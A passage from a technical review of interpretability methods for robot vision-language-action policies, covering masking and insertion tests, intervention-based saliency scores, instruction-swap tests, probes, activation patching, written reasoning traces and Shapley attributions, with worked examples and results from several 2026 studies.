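| LIBERO, keep 70% | 80.0 | 80.8 | 78.2 | 86.0 |

Lower numbers mean a better map in the masking rows, and higher numbers do in the insertion rows. On Meta-World, GRAF-VLA was much better than raw attention at finding the patches the policy needed. On LIBERO, shallow raw attention did better when the researchers hid 10% of the image or kept 30%, and GRAF-VLA overtook it only when most of the image was visible. The gaps of 17 and 18 points at 10% masking are too large to be chance with 500 and 400 episodes per condition. Neither method is better in every case, so an engineer with a different policy or different cameras would have to run the test again.

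The column for all layers shows that on Meta-World, keeping the patches ranked highest by attention averaged over every layer gave lower success than keeping random patches, at both 10% and 30%. Random patches may have been more useful to the policy because they give at least a coarse view of the whole scene. Averaging over every layer may therefore be a poor default for a first attention map, even though it seems neutral.

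### One movement or a whole task

Agrawal and colleagues also ran a single-step test, which gave a different ranking on Meta-World. The robot always moved according to the unaltered images. At each observation, the researchers ran the policy again on the altered images and measured the distance between the two action chunks. Hiding the 20% of patches ranked highest by raw attention shifted the chunk by 15.1 units, compared with 14.8 for GRAF-VLA. At 60% the shifts were 22.1 and 20.4, and hiding the entire image gave 27.6. Raw attention also did slightly better in the insertion test, except when only 20% of the patches were visible. On LIBERO, raw attention again did slightly better in the single-step test.

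The single-step distance does not distinguish harmless changes to the original plan from harmful ones. An arm that passes two centimetres higher over the table could get the same number as an arm that heads for the wrong bottle. The distance may also include movements that never happen, because the chunk contains 50 actions and, on Meta-World, the robot carries out only the first 15 before it looks again. In the closed-loop test, the robot acts on the altered images, and only the outcome of the task is measured. A small error puts the gripper in a slightly wrong place, the next altered image shows it there, and the policy either recovers or drifts further away. A map can therefore identify patches that strongly affect the single-step distance and still miss the ones on which success depends.

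A failure analyst trying to find out what produced a particular reach needs the single-step test, ideally with the distance restricted to the command in question. The closed-loop test is more useful to an approver. But Agrawal and colleagues' single-step figures don't include random patches, so readers can use them to compare the two maps but not to tell whether either does better than chance.

The tuning may also have helped GRAF-VLA in the closed-loop test, and may explain some of the gap on Meta-World. Agrawal and colleagues ran the same test on other random seeds and chose the combination of GRAF-VLA's four settings that scored best, while raw attention kept its published settings. Raw attention's lead on LIBERO is more striking because GRAF-VLA had been tuned there too.

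The averages don't explain some odd features of the GRAF-VLA maps. When the robot was told to put a bowl on a plate, the initial map mostly highlighted a bottle. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the bottle may have mattered as an obstacle near the arm's path. Hiding only the bottle, or moving it aside, would show whether the planned path changes. The LIBERO maps also highlight irrelevant corners of the image, which the researchers attribute to the reuse of background patches, an effect that Darcet and colleagues described. Agrawal and colleagues expect that hiding a corner patch would change little, but did not test this. Even if they are right, the result would be hard to interpret, because masking removes only what the camera saw in the corner, and later layers can still fill the emptied patch with information from elsewhere.

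### A score built from random masks

The tests so far start with a map and then check it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, build the map out of interventions in the first place. Their Interventional Significance Score (ISS) comes from running the policy many times on randomly blurred images and recording how much the action changes each time:

1. Run the policy on the clean images to get the action *a*\*.
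2. Draw *N* random masks on a coarse grid of 7 × 7 cells, in which each cell stays clear with probability *p*, and enlarge them to the size of the image.
3. For each mask *k*, blur the image wherever the mask covers it and run the policy again to get *a*ₖ.
4. Add the squared change ‖*a*ₖ − *a*\*‖² to the score of every region that mask *k* blurred.
5. Divide each total by *N*(1 − *p*), the number of times that a region is blurred on average.

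With four masks at *p* = 0.5, two might blur the ketchup bottle and change the action by 0.09 and 0.07, while the other two blur a stretch of wall and change it by 0.01 and 0.03. The bottle scores (0.09 + 0.07)/2 = 0.08 and the wall scores 0.02. The wall doesn't score zero because every mask that covers it also covers other things. Only the ranking is informative, and it is noisy when there are few masks.

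Zhang and colleagues chose *N* = 100 and *p* = 0.3. Their algorithm defines *p* so that about 70% of the image is blurred each time, but elsewhere they call *p* the masking probability, which would mean blurring about 30%. Anyone who wants to reproduce the score should check the code, since a policy may behave very differently when it sees 30% of the scene rather than 70%.

They then use the score to measure how much a policy relies on the wrong things. A simulator labels each part of the image as the robot, as an object or surface the task requires, or as nuisance (walls, reflections and distractor objects). The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) is the share of the highest-scoring region that falls on nuisance. A high ratio would warn operators about the policy that relied on the blue mat, but only if someone had labelled the mat as nuisance rather than as a supporting surface.

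To test the score, Zhang and colleagues altered only the nuisance parts of the image in 1,000 episodes of π0.5. They changed the texture, warped the shapes or blurred random areas, then checked whether the map changed more in episodes where the action changed more. With ISS, the correlation between the two changes was 0.78 for texture, 0.64 for warping and 0.72 for blurring, compared with 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 with attention.

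This comparison favors ISS, because ISS measures how the action changes after blurring and the test gives higher scores to maps that change when the action does. One of the three alterations even uses the same kind of blurred 7 × 7 mask as ISS. The attention maps come from the last layer of the image encoder, before the network has combined the image with the instruction, so they could not have shown which item the robot was going for. Attention from the action decoder, or GRAF-VLA, would have been a fairer comparison. Even a map that changes whenever the action changes may highlight the wrong object. Checking for this requires hiding the highlighted object and comparing the effect with that of hiding something else.

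### Does the nuisance ratio predict failure?

Zhang and colleagues also compared the NMR with task success. They trained π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on those and 23 new ones, with 25 attempts per task for each of five random seeds. It succeeded in 59% of attempts on the familiar tasks and 24% on the new ones. The correlation between the NMR and the success rate was −0.77, so the policy tended to succeed less often on tasks where it responded more to the background.

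The correlation of −0.77 is strong, but the researchers tried cut-offs at the top 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20% of the map and adopted 10% because it gave the strongest correlation. The other four correlations were also negative, so the pattern doesn't depend on this choice, but anyone who applies the 10% cut-off to a new policy should expect a weaker relation. The 205 data points are also not fully independent. On many tasks, all five seeds had the same or nearly the same success rate, so there are closer to 41 separate observations.

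A correlation across tasks also doesn't show what causes the failures. The policy never managed to put a ring on a peg, a task it had trained on, but that may have been because the task demands precision. If small objects make a task difficult and also leave more room in the image for high scores on the background, the ratio will correlate with success even when the policy isn't using a spurious cue. An approver would want to know whether the ratio rises within the same task when the policy is about to fail, or whether training that lowers the ratio also prevents failures, but the study tested neither.

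The ratio also varied by camera. In one episode where the robot had to close a jar, nuisance made up 2% to 15% of the top region in the wrist camera's image and 24% to 56% in the front camera's, depending on how the researchers had altered the scene. Outside a simulator, someone also has to supply the nuisance labels, usually with a segmentation network, and any mistakes the network makes distort the ratio.

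ISS takes 5.18 seconds per observation, compared with 0.079 seconds for one ordinary run of the policy. Like other perturbation maps, it therefore suits later analysis rather than live supervision, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Their robot plans a new movement every 0.4 seconds, so scoring every plan in a 30-second episode would take between six and seven minutes.

Squared changes can also be misleading when a policy has more than one good option, because the mathematical argument for using them assumes that the policy's possible actions cluster around a single average. If an arm can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, blurring an unimportant detail might make it switch sides and produce a very large score. Flow-matching decoders, including the one in π0.5, can represent both routes, so the problem may well arise in practice.

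### Strange images

Every patch test shows the policy an image it probably never saw in training. If the arm stalls when a grey square covers the bottle, the policy may have lost information it needed, or the square itself may have disrupted it. Random patches only partly control for this, because the top patches of a map often form one solid block over an object while random patches are scattered, and a network may handle many small holes much better than one large one. A stricter control would move the block to another part of the image without changing its shape.

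What replaces the hidden part of an image also matters. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework*, compare a policy's action with the action it would choose without the camera images, and use the difference to correct the movement. They tried replacing the images with zeros, with the image's average value, and with a heavily noised copy. On the longest LIBERO tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 95.0% of attempts with zeros, 92.8% with the average and 92.0% with noise. This suggests that a policy's reaction to a missing image depends on what replaces it, though the higher success rate doesn't make zeros the right choice for testing a map. Repeating a patch test with two or three replacements is an easy precaution, and a ranking that stays the same across all of them deserves more confidence.

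The same study shows that a policy's action may depend more on other inputs than on the image. In LIBERO, blanking the images of X-VLA, another policy, changed its action by 0.67 units, while blanking its joint readings changed it by 1.59. In simulations of a different robot, blanking the images had more than ten times the effect of blanking the joint readings. With π0.5, the relative effect of the two inputs changed within a single task, around the moments when the gripper closed and opened. When a policy relies mainly on joint readings, hiding any part of the image will have little effect, so a faithful map and a useless one will score about the same. It therefore makes sense to blank each whole input once before comparing patches.

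### Redundant cues

Suppose the grocery robot has one camera above the table and another on its wrist, and both show the ketchup bottle. Hiding the bottle in just one image doesn't change what the robot does, because the other camera still shows it. Testing each image separately would therefore suggest that the bottle is irrelevant. Only hiding it in both images at once shows how much the policy depends on it.

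Agrawal and colleagues suspect that something like this happened on LIBERO, where the second camera may have made up for patches missing from the first, but they left the question open. Their results with random patches are consistent with this explanation. Raising the share of hidden patches from 10% to 30% lowered the success rate by 4 points on LIBERO and almost 17 on Meta-World, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

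Insertion tests help when cues are redundant, because one cue is often enough on its own. If the arm still finds the bottle when only the overhead image shows it, that view carries the information. Random masks also help because they hide many things at once. If each mask blurs 70% of the cells, independently in the two views, then 70% of the masks that hide the bottle from one camera also hide it from the other, and both views receive a high score. A method that hides one patch at a time would miss the importance of both views.

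Redundant cues are most dangerous when one of them is spurious. In the demonstrations with the blue mat, the mat and the request for ketchup always went together. Covering the mat with a neutral patch might leave the movement unchanged, because the request still points to the ketchup, and an engineer could wrongly conclude that the policy ignores the mat. Covering the mat only removes a cue, so to find out which cue the policy follows when the two conflict, the engineer has to leave the blue mat in view and ask for milk. A policy that was unaffected by the patch could still fetch ketchup in this test, because the mat now gives it the wrong information.

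### Sharp attention and correct answers

A map can pass these tests and still not help predict whether the robot is about to make a mistake. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, examined three models that answer questions about images. They measured how concentrated the attention was and how many separate spots it fell on, and compared both with whether the answer was right. Over 3,090 questions, the correlations were close to zero (−0.012 and 0.001). In one case, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, focused its attention on one compact area and wrongly answered no.

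Hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention still lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in one model and 11.3 in another. Comparing these drops with the effect of hiding a random 30% would make them more informative. The models depended on the patches with the most attention but could process them incorrectly. Similarly, a robot might attend to the ketchup bottle and depend on it completely, yet close its gripper a centimetre too early.

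Mann and colleagues got much better predictions by training a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using the numbers inside one layer of each model. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in the picture, the classifier scored 0.956 and 0.971 for two of the models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For PaliGemma it scored only 0.738. None of these models was controlling a robot, but π0.5 is built on PaliGemma, so an error warning for that policy that used the same method might be considerably less reliable than the best results suggest.

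## Checking whether the robot follows its instruction

If a robot has always fetched ketchup in a particular scene, fetching it again on request doesn't show whether the policy used the request. In an instruction-swap test, the tester checks this by leaving the scene unchanged, naming another visible object and watching where the arm goes. The test needs no access to the network's internals. It also produces known mistakes, which an engineer can use to check whether an attention map or a written reason would have warned the operator.

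### Naming another object

1. Fix the objects, the arm's starting position and, where possible, the decoder's starting noise.
2. Run the usual instruction to confirm that the robot can do the task.
3. Change only the name of the object, choosing one that is visible, within reach and familiar from training.
4. Record which object the arm commits to, separately from whether it completes the task.
5. Repeat with the other objects and several starting positions.

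The fourth step matters because a robot that reaches for the milk and drops it has still followed the instruction. The fifth step takes many swaps because a robot that goes for the wrong item one time in ten still has about a 4% chance of passing 30 in a row.

Jiang and colleagues ran this test on two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict future camera images as well as movements. In each LIBERO-Object scene, they replaced the original target's name with the name of each of the other five groceries in turn. They also tested the two VLAs on a real robot in six scenes.

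Results after the change of target, in per cent of trials:

| Setting | Policy | Went for original target | Went for new target | Completed original target | Completed new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 86.5 | 13.0 | 69.5 | 11.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 96.5 | 1.3 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 98.3 | 0.5 | 95.0 | 0.0 |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 96.3 | 1.8 | 84.4 | 1.3 |
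| Real world | π0.5 | 80.8 | 10.8 | 74.2 | 5.8 |
| Real world | GR00T N1.7 | 94.2 | 4.2 | 90.8 | 3.3 |

With the original instructions, all four policies completed at least 98% of the LIBERO-Object tasks, so the usual benchmark score did not reveal the problem. With altered instructions, the arms mostly fetched the wrong item competently, which is harder for a supervisor to notice than a fumble.

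### The words matter, but not enough

The policies did respond somewhat to language. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the object names with random nouns, as in "pick up the volcano and place it in the umbrella", and checked whether the robot still did the original task. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5's success rate fell only from 98.2% to 96.6%. When they replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, it fell to 64.9%, so the robot still delivered the original item about two times in three, even though the instruction no longer mentioned it.

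On LIBERO-Goal, a suite whose tasks differ mainly in what the robot should achieve, giving π0.5 unrelated sentences as instructions cut its success from 98.0% to 11.7%. The scene probably reveals much less about the task there. An approver who tested the policy only on that suite would get a far better impression of how well it follows instructions than one who used LIBERO-Object.

Jiang and colleagues then looked at how the movement takes shape inside the decoder. They converted each layer's intermediate result into a movement and compared these movements across instructions, keeping the images and starting noise fixed. Naming another visible object changed the movement more than naming an absent one, and an unrelated sentence generally changed it most. This analysis used one successful run per policy and measured only the size of the change, not whether the new movement headed for the milk.

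### Probes, and why readable information may go unused

A probe is a small classifier that tries to recover a fact from a network's internal numbers while the network itself stays unchanged. Mann and colleagues used one to tell right answers from wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues used probes to find out whether π0.5 and GR00T still held the name of the new target at the moment they ignored it. For each layer, they averaged the internal numbers of the instruction's tokens into one list *h* and gave every possible target *c* a score:

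score(*c*) = w_c·*h* + b_c

The probe predicts the target with the highest score. Training fits the weights w_c and constants b_c to labelled examples, with a penalty on large weights, and the probe is then tested on other examples. The data came from 60 combinations of scene and target in LIBERO-Object and 36 in the real world. The probes identified the new target almost perfectly.

A policy can encode the instruction, and the instruction can affect its output, without the policy having identified what the person wanted. For example, suppose the network holds two numbers, *s* for the scene (+1 if it usually calls for ketchup, −1 for milk) and *n* for the name in the instruction (+1 for ketchup, −1 for milk). The decoder computes 0.9*s* + 0.1*n* and reaches for the ketchup if the result is positive. When someone asks for milk in the ketchup scene, the result is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the arm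 still goes for the ketchup because the scene has more weight than the name. Yet a probe can read *n* without error, and the instruction did affect the calculation, since asking for ketchup would have given 1.0.

The perfect score is also less impressive than it sounds, because the probe reads the tokens through which the word "milk" entered the network. The score shows that the word was preserved during processing, but not that the network connected it with the carton on the table. A screen that used such a probe to display "target: milk" would have reassured the supervisor in nearly all of these failures.

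To find other signs of what had gone wrong, Jiang and colleagues examined π0.5's internal representations of the instructions. Before fine-tuning on LIBERO, these grouped mainly by target. Afterwards, those in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene, although the probes could still recover the target. In one example, the researchers changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the words "BBQ sauce" stayed on the tomato sauce, which the arm then picked up. In this case, the attention map would have warned an operator who knew to look at the attention from those words.

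By the value-weighted attention measure, the instruction's share in π0.5's movements was 26% to 28% on LIBERO and only about 2% on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated two-armed tasks. But unrelated sentences cut the policy's success by about a third on both LIBERO-Object and RoboTwin's standard scenes. The words can evidently have a considerable effect on the outcome even when their share of the attention is small.

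None of this identifies the cause of the failures, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim that it does. They say the probes don't show that the policy uses the information, the attention example doesn't establish that attention plays a causal role, and the shift towards scenes is consistent with the failures but doesn't explain them. Finding the cause requires intervening inside the network.

### Two ways to end up at the wrong object

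In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did intervene, but they began with a more discriminating swap test, which separates two reasons an arm can go to the wrong object. With a scene shortcut, the policy performs the usual task for the scene, whatever the instruction. With an instruction shortcut, the policy goes to where the newly named object stood in training, even if something else is there now. For example, a robot that learned to fetch milk from the back left corner might go there when asked for milk and pick up butter instead.

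To tell these apart, the requested object's current place, its usual place and the place of the scene's original target must all differ. Zhang and colleagues found five suitable pairs of scene and request in LIBERO-Object and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA, two other VLAs, each went to the original target's place in all 100 of their episodes, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200. π0 and π0-FAST, two relatives of π0.5, went to the requested object's usual place in 197 and 191 of 200 episodes. π0.5 did so in 157 and reached the requested object in only 2.

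Fixing a scene shortcut requires demonstrations of several different requests in the same scene, while fixing an instruction shortcut requires demonstrations with the same object in many places. Some of the failures that Jiang and colleagues counted may have come from instruction shortcuts, because LIBERO-Object uses just two positions for its requested objects. The new target therefore often has the same usual place as the original one, and both shortcuts then lead to the original object.

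But this can't explain the whole difference between the studies. π0.5 went to either the original or the new target in 99.5% of trials in Jiang and colleagues' test, but it went to a third place most of the time in Zhang and colleagues' test. The two groups chose different pairs and may have trained or configured the policy differently. Finding out how a particular robot fails requires testing the version of the policy that will run on it.

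An average can also hide how a policy succeeds. On the object-swap tasks of LIBERO-PRO, another benchmark, π0.5 reached the requested object in 13% of episodes. About three quarters of those successes came from one task, fetching the alphabet soup, which it reached every time. π0 also reached the soup every time, although it had never reached the requested object in its 200 episodes with the five pairs above. The soup was probably in its usual place, and if so, these successes are weak evidence that the policies follow instructions.

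### The name finds the object and the arm doesn't

Zhang and colleagues also measured attention from the name of the requested object to the patches of the main camera image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's attention from the name that fell on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine moved objects, π0.5's attention on the requested object was 6.4 times the image average. For the four other VLAs they measured this way, it was 0.8 to 1.5 times the average.

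π0.5 therefore gave the most convincing maps. In the swap test, the name's attention on the requested object was 4.5 times the image average, compared with 2.3 for the object in its usual place and 1.0 for the scene's original target. A supervisor watching this map would have expected the arm to fetch the right item, and it almost never did. This is the opposite of the tomato sauce example, where the map and the arm agreed on the wrong object.

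A weak response to an object's name may be the more useful signal. π0.5's attention didn't favour the BBQ sauce when the instruction named it, and none of the corrections that Zhang and colleagues later tried helped the arm reach the sauce after it had been moved a long way. π0 also responded weakly to the names of moved objects, yet it reached all its targets in the original scenes, so a weak response doesn't mean that the next reach will fail. An approver can treat it as a warning about what may happen when someone rearranges the table, but it is much less useful to a supervisor watching a routine run.

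To test whether π0.5 used what its attention had located, Zhang and colleagues blocked the two routes by which the instruction can reach the action tokens. The action tokens can attend to the words directly, or to image tokens that have themselves attended to the words. The researchers blocked one route at a time by setting its attention weights to zero, leaving the images and instruction unchanged. They then ran 200 episodes in which the requested object had swapped places with another.

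- With both routes open, the arm reached the moved object in 29 episodes.
- With the route through the image closed, it reached the object in none.
- With the direct route closed, it reached the object in 64.

These counts leave out two tasks in which the object had moved to another object's usual place, because a shortcut could have led the arm there. Closing the direct route raised task success from 15 to 81 of all 200 episodes. So π0.5 did use the location it had found, but the direct route pulled the arm back towards the usual place. In the original scenes, where both routes point to the same spot, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route closed.

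Attention from the action tokens would not have revealed this conflict. Closing the direct route more than doubled the number of reaches, but the action tokens' attention to the moved object rose by only about 4% in the typical episode. Someone comparing the two attention maps would have seen almost no difference, even though the policy usually missed the object before the change and did much better after it.

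The diagnosis also led to a repair. At each step of the decoder, Zhang and colleagues measured how much each route changed the direction *v* in which the decoder shifts the action. They then strengthened the effect of the image route, *v*_g, and removed that of the direct route, *v*_d:

*v*_new = *v* + 5*v*_g − *v*_d

In 500 episodes with moved objects, this raised task success from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining, while success on the original tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. It helped less when the scene stayed the same and only the request changed. Across three suites, the arm reached the requested target in 50.4% of episodes, up from 44.6%. Each calculation took about 0.25 seconds, up from about 0.16 seconds.

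A repair that works on new episodes is good evidence that the diagnosis was at least partly right. The separation isn't clean, though, because the words that the action tokens read directly have already exchanged information with the image, and image tokens can carry habits learned in training as well as locations. All the experiments used one type of robot arm in simulation.

### Activation patching and its shortcut

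Activation patching replaces information with information from another run, rather than removing it as closing a route does, and can show more precisely where a choice arises. A failure analyst could run the policy on the same image with "ketchup" and then with "milk", and save the network's internal numbers, or activations, from both runs. The analyst could then copy one layer's activations from the milk run into the ketchup run and let the network finish its calculation. If the arm now heads for the milk, that layer carries enough information to change the choice. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Swann and colleagues in which copying image tokens between runs redirected π0.5 in this way.

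Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, applied the method to the action decoders of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and altered the instruction in five ways: with synonyms, with more general words, with reversed directions such as "right" for "left", with the names of absent objects, and by deleting it. They then copied activations from the run with the original instruction into the run with the altered one. If M is the decoder's prediction error, the effect of layer ℓ is

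effect(ℓ) = M(altered run with layer ℓ from the original run) − M(altered run)

Each layer or position needs another run, which soon becomes expensive. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run with each instruction and one backward pass. It multiplies the difference between the original and altered activations by the gradient of M in the altered run:

estimate(ℓ) = (a_original − a_altered) · ∂M/∂a_altered

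The estimate assumes that M changes at a constant rate between the two activations, and it can be badly wrong when M doesn't. Suppose M = *a*² − *a*, with *a* = 0 in the altered run and *a* = 2 in the original run. Copying the original activation into the altered run raises M from 0 to 2, so the true effect is 2. The gradient at *a* = 0 is −1, so attribution patching gives 2 × (−1) = −2, which has the wrong sign and matches the true size only by coincidence.

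Wulff and Cangelosi compared attribution patching, the fast method, with true patching on a selection of layers. For GR00T, the correlation was 0.946, so the fast method was a good substitute. For π0.5 it was 0.089, which is no better than chance. The worst errors came from reversed directions, where attribution patching predicted effects close to zero or slightly positive and true patching found strongly negative ones. Leaving those cases out raised the correlation only to 0.097. An analyst who trusted the fast method on π0.5 could spend days examining the wrong layers. Running true patching on a sample of layers first would show whether the fast method is reliable for a given policy.

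Even an accurate patching result doesn't show that a policy follows instructions. Wulff and Cangelosi measured every error against the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from the left plate to the right one, the movement will depart from the demonstration whether the policy follows the new instruction or is merely disrupted by it, and the effect will look large in both cases. The study didn't let the robot act on the altered instructions, and it rightly concludes only that the words influence the movement, without claiming to establish whether that influence is correct.

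In a result that bears on the swap tests, naming an object that wasn't in the scene had almost the same estimated effect on GR00T as using a synonym for the right one. That fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that random nouns did little harm on LIBERO-Object, and it suggests that the robot may not hesitate when a request makes no sense. Reversing directions in the instruction had some of the largest estimated effects in GR00T, although it barely changed the overall pattern of similarities between the model's internal representations. So the size of an internal change is a poor guide to its importance, just as a probe's accuracy is.

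### Written reasons that the decoder may not read

A sentence such as "the milk is behind the ketchup, so the arm should go around it" would be much easier for an operator to use than a list of patching effects, but it explains something only if the action decoder uses it. Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PARC*, trained π0.5 with two existing kinds of written reasoning, one describing plans, objects and the robot's state, and the other naming the current subtask. In both cases the decoder attended heavily to the images and little to the text.

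Puthumanaillam and colleagues treat this as a diagnostic sign, not as proof that the text had no effect, but their explanation is plausible. A list of objects or the next subtask usually follows from the image and the instruction. The decoder already has both, so it can learn to move correctly without the text, and nothing in training pushes it to use the text. If such a policy takes the ketchup while the screen shows a sensible plan for fetching the milk, the plan gives the operator false reassurance.

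Their alternative, ARC, changes both the text and the training. Each written reason, or trace, covers the current state, why it matters, what could happen next, the effect the robot should produce, the action that would produce it, what to avoid, and whether the task is complete. Language models generated these traces for about 75,000 recorded demonstrations. With this training, the decoder attended substantially more to the text, especially to the parts that linked the situation to the intended effect and the action.

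Better text was not enough by itself. When π0.5 had seen only correct traces in training, contradictory traces for the same scene changed its movements very little. This is a direct test of the kind an attention map can't replace. To make the policy more responsive, the researchers swapped about 5% of the traces for ones that contradicted the demonstration and added a penalty if the policy still moved much as the demonstrator had:

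penalty = max(0, 0.3 − *d*)²

Here *d* is the average difference between the predicted and demonstrated movements, on a normalized scale. The penalty is 0.04 when *d* is 0.1, and zero when *d* is 0.3 or more. A larger world-action model, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, moved differently when the traces conflicted even without the penalty, and adding it had no measurable effect.

The contradictory traces for π0.5 were all instructions not to grasp the target. The penalty therefore trains the policy to avoid the demonstrated movement, but not where to go instead. A policy could avoid the penalty by stopping or drifting aside. On a benchmark of 120 simulated tasks, success rose from 28.0% to 45.3% with ordinary instructions and from 15.2% to 45.1% with vague ones. This suggests that the traces help, but a policy can benefit from them on average and still ignore the trace on the screen at a critical moment.

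A separate vision-language model also writes the traces while the robot works, using the camera images and the instruction, though an operator might assume the policy writes them. The policy receives the traces as an extra input, so they are closer to advice to the policy than to an account of its calculations. In one run on a real robot, the trace changed about once a second, while the robot controlled its arm 15 times a second. If a new trace arrives late or in the wrong format, the old one stays in use. Even a slow-moving arm can cover 20 centimetres in a second, so the displayed reason may describe a situation that has already passed.

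This arrangement can still give a useful warning. If someone asks for milk and the trace names the ketchup, a supervisor can stop the arm before it reaches the ketchup, provided that the policy tends to follow its traces. If it doesn't, the warning may be a false alarm, and even a trace that names the milk is little evidence that the arm will go to it. An engineer can measure how well the policy follows its traces with another swap test, changing the object named in the trace from ketchup to milk while keeping the images, instruction and starting noise the same, and checking whether the planned movement turns towards the milk.

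Any such display needs testing on swapped requests as well as ordinary runs. In Zhang and colleagues' original scenes, π0.5 reached the requested object in all 200 episodes. A caption that simply repeated the instruction, such as "reaching for the milk", without using any information from the policy would therefore have been right every time in those scenes, but only twice in 200 episodes in their swap test.

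## Computing Shapley attributions for a robot's action

Swapping the instruction shows whether one input changes what the robot does. Shapley values divide a single action among all the inputs, such as how much of an elbow command came from each joint angle and how much from the target's position. They are easiest to compute for policies that take a short list of readings and hardest for policies that work from images. Hickling, Zenati and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications*, listed SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values, as one of the two most frequently used ways of scoring a model's inputs.

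### The formula and its axioms

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised Shapley values in 1953 to divide what the players of a game earn together. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties can pass a law, but no party can pass one alone. If the parties join a vote one after another in random order, the second to join always creates the majority, and each party is equally likely to be second. All three therefore have a Shapley value of 1/3, despite their different sizes.

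For a robot policy, the players are the input features, and v(C) is the output when only the features in the set C are known. With n features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orders in which exactly the features in C come before *i*. The second bracket is the change in the output when *i* is added to C. The formula therefore gives the average change in the output from revealing *i*, over all orders in which the features could be revealed.

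Shapley proved that only this division satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none known.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set of other features get the same attribution.
- Nullity: a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Linearity: if an output is a weighted sum of two other outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

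The axioms do not determine how to compute v. A neural network needs all its inputs to produce an action, so someone has to decide what the policy would do if a joint angle were unknown. Much of the dispute about Shapley explanations concerns this decision.

### From a robot's log to a set of numbers

1. Choose one number to explain, such as the elbow command.
2. Choose a background, a collection of recorded states from which to fill in hidden features.
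3. Start with all features hidden, reveal them one at a time in a random order, and record how much the output changes at each step.
4. Repeat with other orders and other background states, and average the changes for each feature.
5. Check that the averages add up to the current output minus the average output over the background.

In the first step, the engineer could also choose to explain the policy's expected reward or, if the policy picks from a fixed list of actions, the probability of one action. With a flow-matching decoder, the starting noise has to stay the same throughout, as in the patch tests.

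An exact calculation for the small policy with 17 inputs would cover 2¹⁷ = 131,072 sets of features, each averaged over many background states. Sampling 500 orders of the features takes 500 × 18 = 9,000 runs, which a network of that size can do quickly. Each extra input doubles the number of sets but adds only one run to each sampled order.

The check in the fifth step catches mistakes such as mixing up two joints or changing the noise between runs. It cannot show that the shares are right, because the changes add up to the full difference in every order, no matter how the engineer filled in the hidden features.

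### Two sensors that always agree

Suppose a robot has two sensors that measure the same thing and always agree. Each reads +1 or −1, equally often. The policy computes the action

*a* = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂)

In normal operation the bracket is zero, so the action equals x₁ whatever the value of c. Training on normal data therefore can't determine c. One training run might end with c = 0 and another with c = 5, and the two robots would move identically.

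The current reading is (1, 1), so the action is 1. The average action over all readings is 0, so the two attributions must add up to 1.

One way of filling in a hidden sensor is to draw its reading independently of the other sensor. This is the marginal method. The hidden reading then averages 0, which gives:

- v(neither sensor) = 0
- v(sensor 1) = 1 + c(1 − 0) = 1 + c
- v(sensor 2) = 0 + c(0 − 1) = −c
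- v(both sensors) = 1

Revealing sensor 1 before sensor 2 adds 1 + c to the action. Revealing it after sensor 2 raises the action from −c to 1, which also adds 1 + c. Revealing sensor 2 adds −c in either order. The attributions are therefore (1 + c, −c), which gives (1, 0) for c = 0 and (6, −5) for c = 5.

The conditional method infers the hidden reading from the known one. If sensor 1 reads 1, so does sensor 2, so the action is 1 once either reading is known. Whichever sensor is revealed first gets an attribution of 1, and the other gets 0. Averaging over the two orders gives attributions of (0.5, 0.5) for any value of c.

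A third method, causal SHAP, fills in the unknown reading with the value it would take if someone set the known reading by hand. Suppose sensor 2 passes on sensor 1's reading. Setting sensor 1 to 1 also sets sensor 2 to 1, so v(sensor 1) = 1. Setting sensor 2 to 1 leaves sensor 1 at its average of 0, so v(sensor 2) = −c. Averaging over both orders gives (1 + c/2, −c/2), or (3.5, −2.5) for c = 5. If neither sensor affects the other and both measure the same outside quantity, the causal method gives the same result as the marginal one.

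| Filling in hidden readings | c = 0 | c = 5 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (1, 0) | (6, −5) | How does the policy's formula use each reading? |
| Conditional | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | How much does each reading reveal about the action in normal operation? |
| Causal, sensor 1 feeding sensor 2 | (1, 0) | (3.5, −2.5) | What does each reading contribute, including through the other sensor? |

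Suppose sensor 2 fails and reads 0. The policy with c = 0 still outputs an action of 1, while the policy with c = 5 jumps from 1 to 6. The marginal attributions of 0 and −5 match these changes, since losing a contribution of −5 raises the action by 5. The conditional attributions are the same for both policies, so an approver could not tell from them that one policy would jump.

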